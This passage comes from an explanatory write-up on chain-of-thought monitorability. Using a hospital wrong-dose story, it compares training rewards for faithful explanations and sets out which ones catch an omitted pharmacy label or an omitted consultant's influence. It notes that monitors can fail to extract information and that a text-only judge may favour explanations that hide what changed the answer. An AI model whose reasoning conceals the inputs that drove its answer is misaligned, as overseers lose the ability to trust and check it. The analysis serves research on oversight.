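They also checked whether the chains affected the answers more, using a version of Du and colleagues' test for steps that change the likely answer. On ethical questions with a cue, the share of chains with at least one such step rose from 24% to 32%. This is weak evidence because the chains also became more than twice as long and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

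Even a chain of thought that shares a lot of information with the output may not help a reader. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that monitoring requires some shared information, but that this is not enough, because a monitor may fail to extract the information or may use it badly.

### Missing events and unmentioned inputs

A reward for disclosure and a reward for causal coverage can conflict. Suppose a developer removes the sentence about the pharmacy label from the hospital story and the model still picks C. The label had no measurable influence on the answer. A rule that rewards only mentions of influential text would therefore penalise an explanation for including the label, even though a reader needs it to understand how the wrong dose reached the patient.

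The table shows each reward applied to two faulty explanations of the broken hip. One leaves out the label, and the other leaves out the consultant, whose opinion changed the answer.

| What training rewards | Would it catch the missing label? | Would it catch the missing consultant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning an insertion only if it changed the answer | Only if developers test the label and it changed the answer | Yes, if they test the consultant's line |
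| Relying on the same words of the prompt as the answer | Only if the label influenced the answer | Sometimes, but wording can depend on the line without mentioning it |
| Letting a simulator predict answers to changed questions | Only if a changed question depends on the label | Yes, if a changed question removes the line |
| Pleasing a judge that sees only the text | Only if the judge notices the gap | No, and it may favour the omission |
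| Supporting each step with evidence | No, if the remaining steps have support | No, and it may penalise the disclosure |
| Sharing information between chain and output | Only if stating the label makes the output more predictable | Rarely, because the line is already in the prompt |
| Answering questions about the events, as in Ghermi and colleagues' film task | Yes, if a question asks about the label | No |

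Only the reward in the bottom row directly targets events in the middle of a story, and its questions have to be written from a reference chain. For the rewards that work best for the consultant, someone has to decide which parts of the prompt to vary.

A developer could combine the two by using separate rewards, one for stating the story's necessary events and one for mentioning the consultant only when the consultant changed the answer. Limiting the disclosure reward to lines outside the story would stop it from penalising the label. None of these studies tested that combination.
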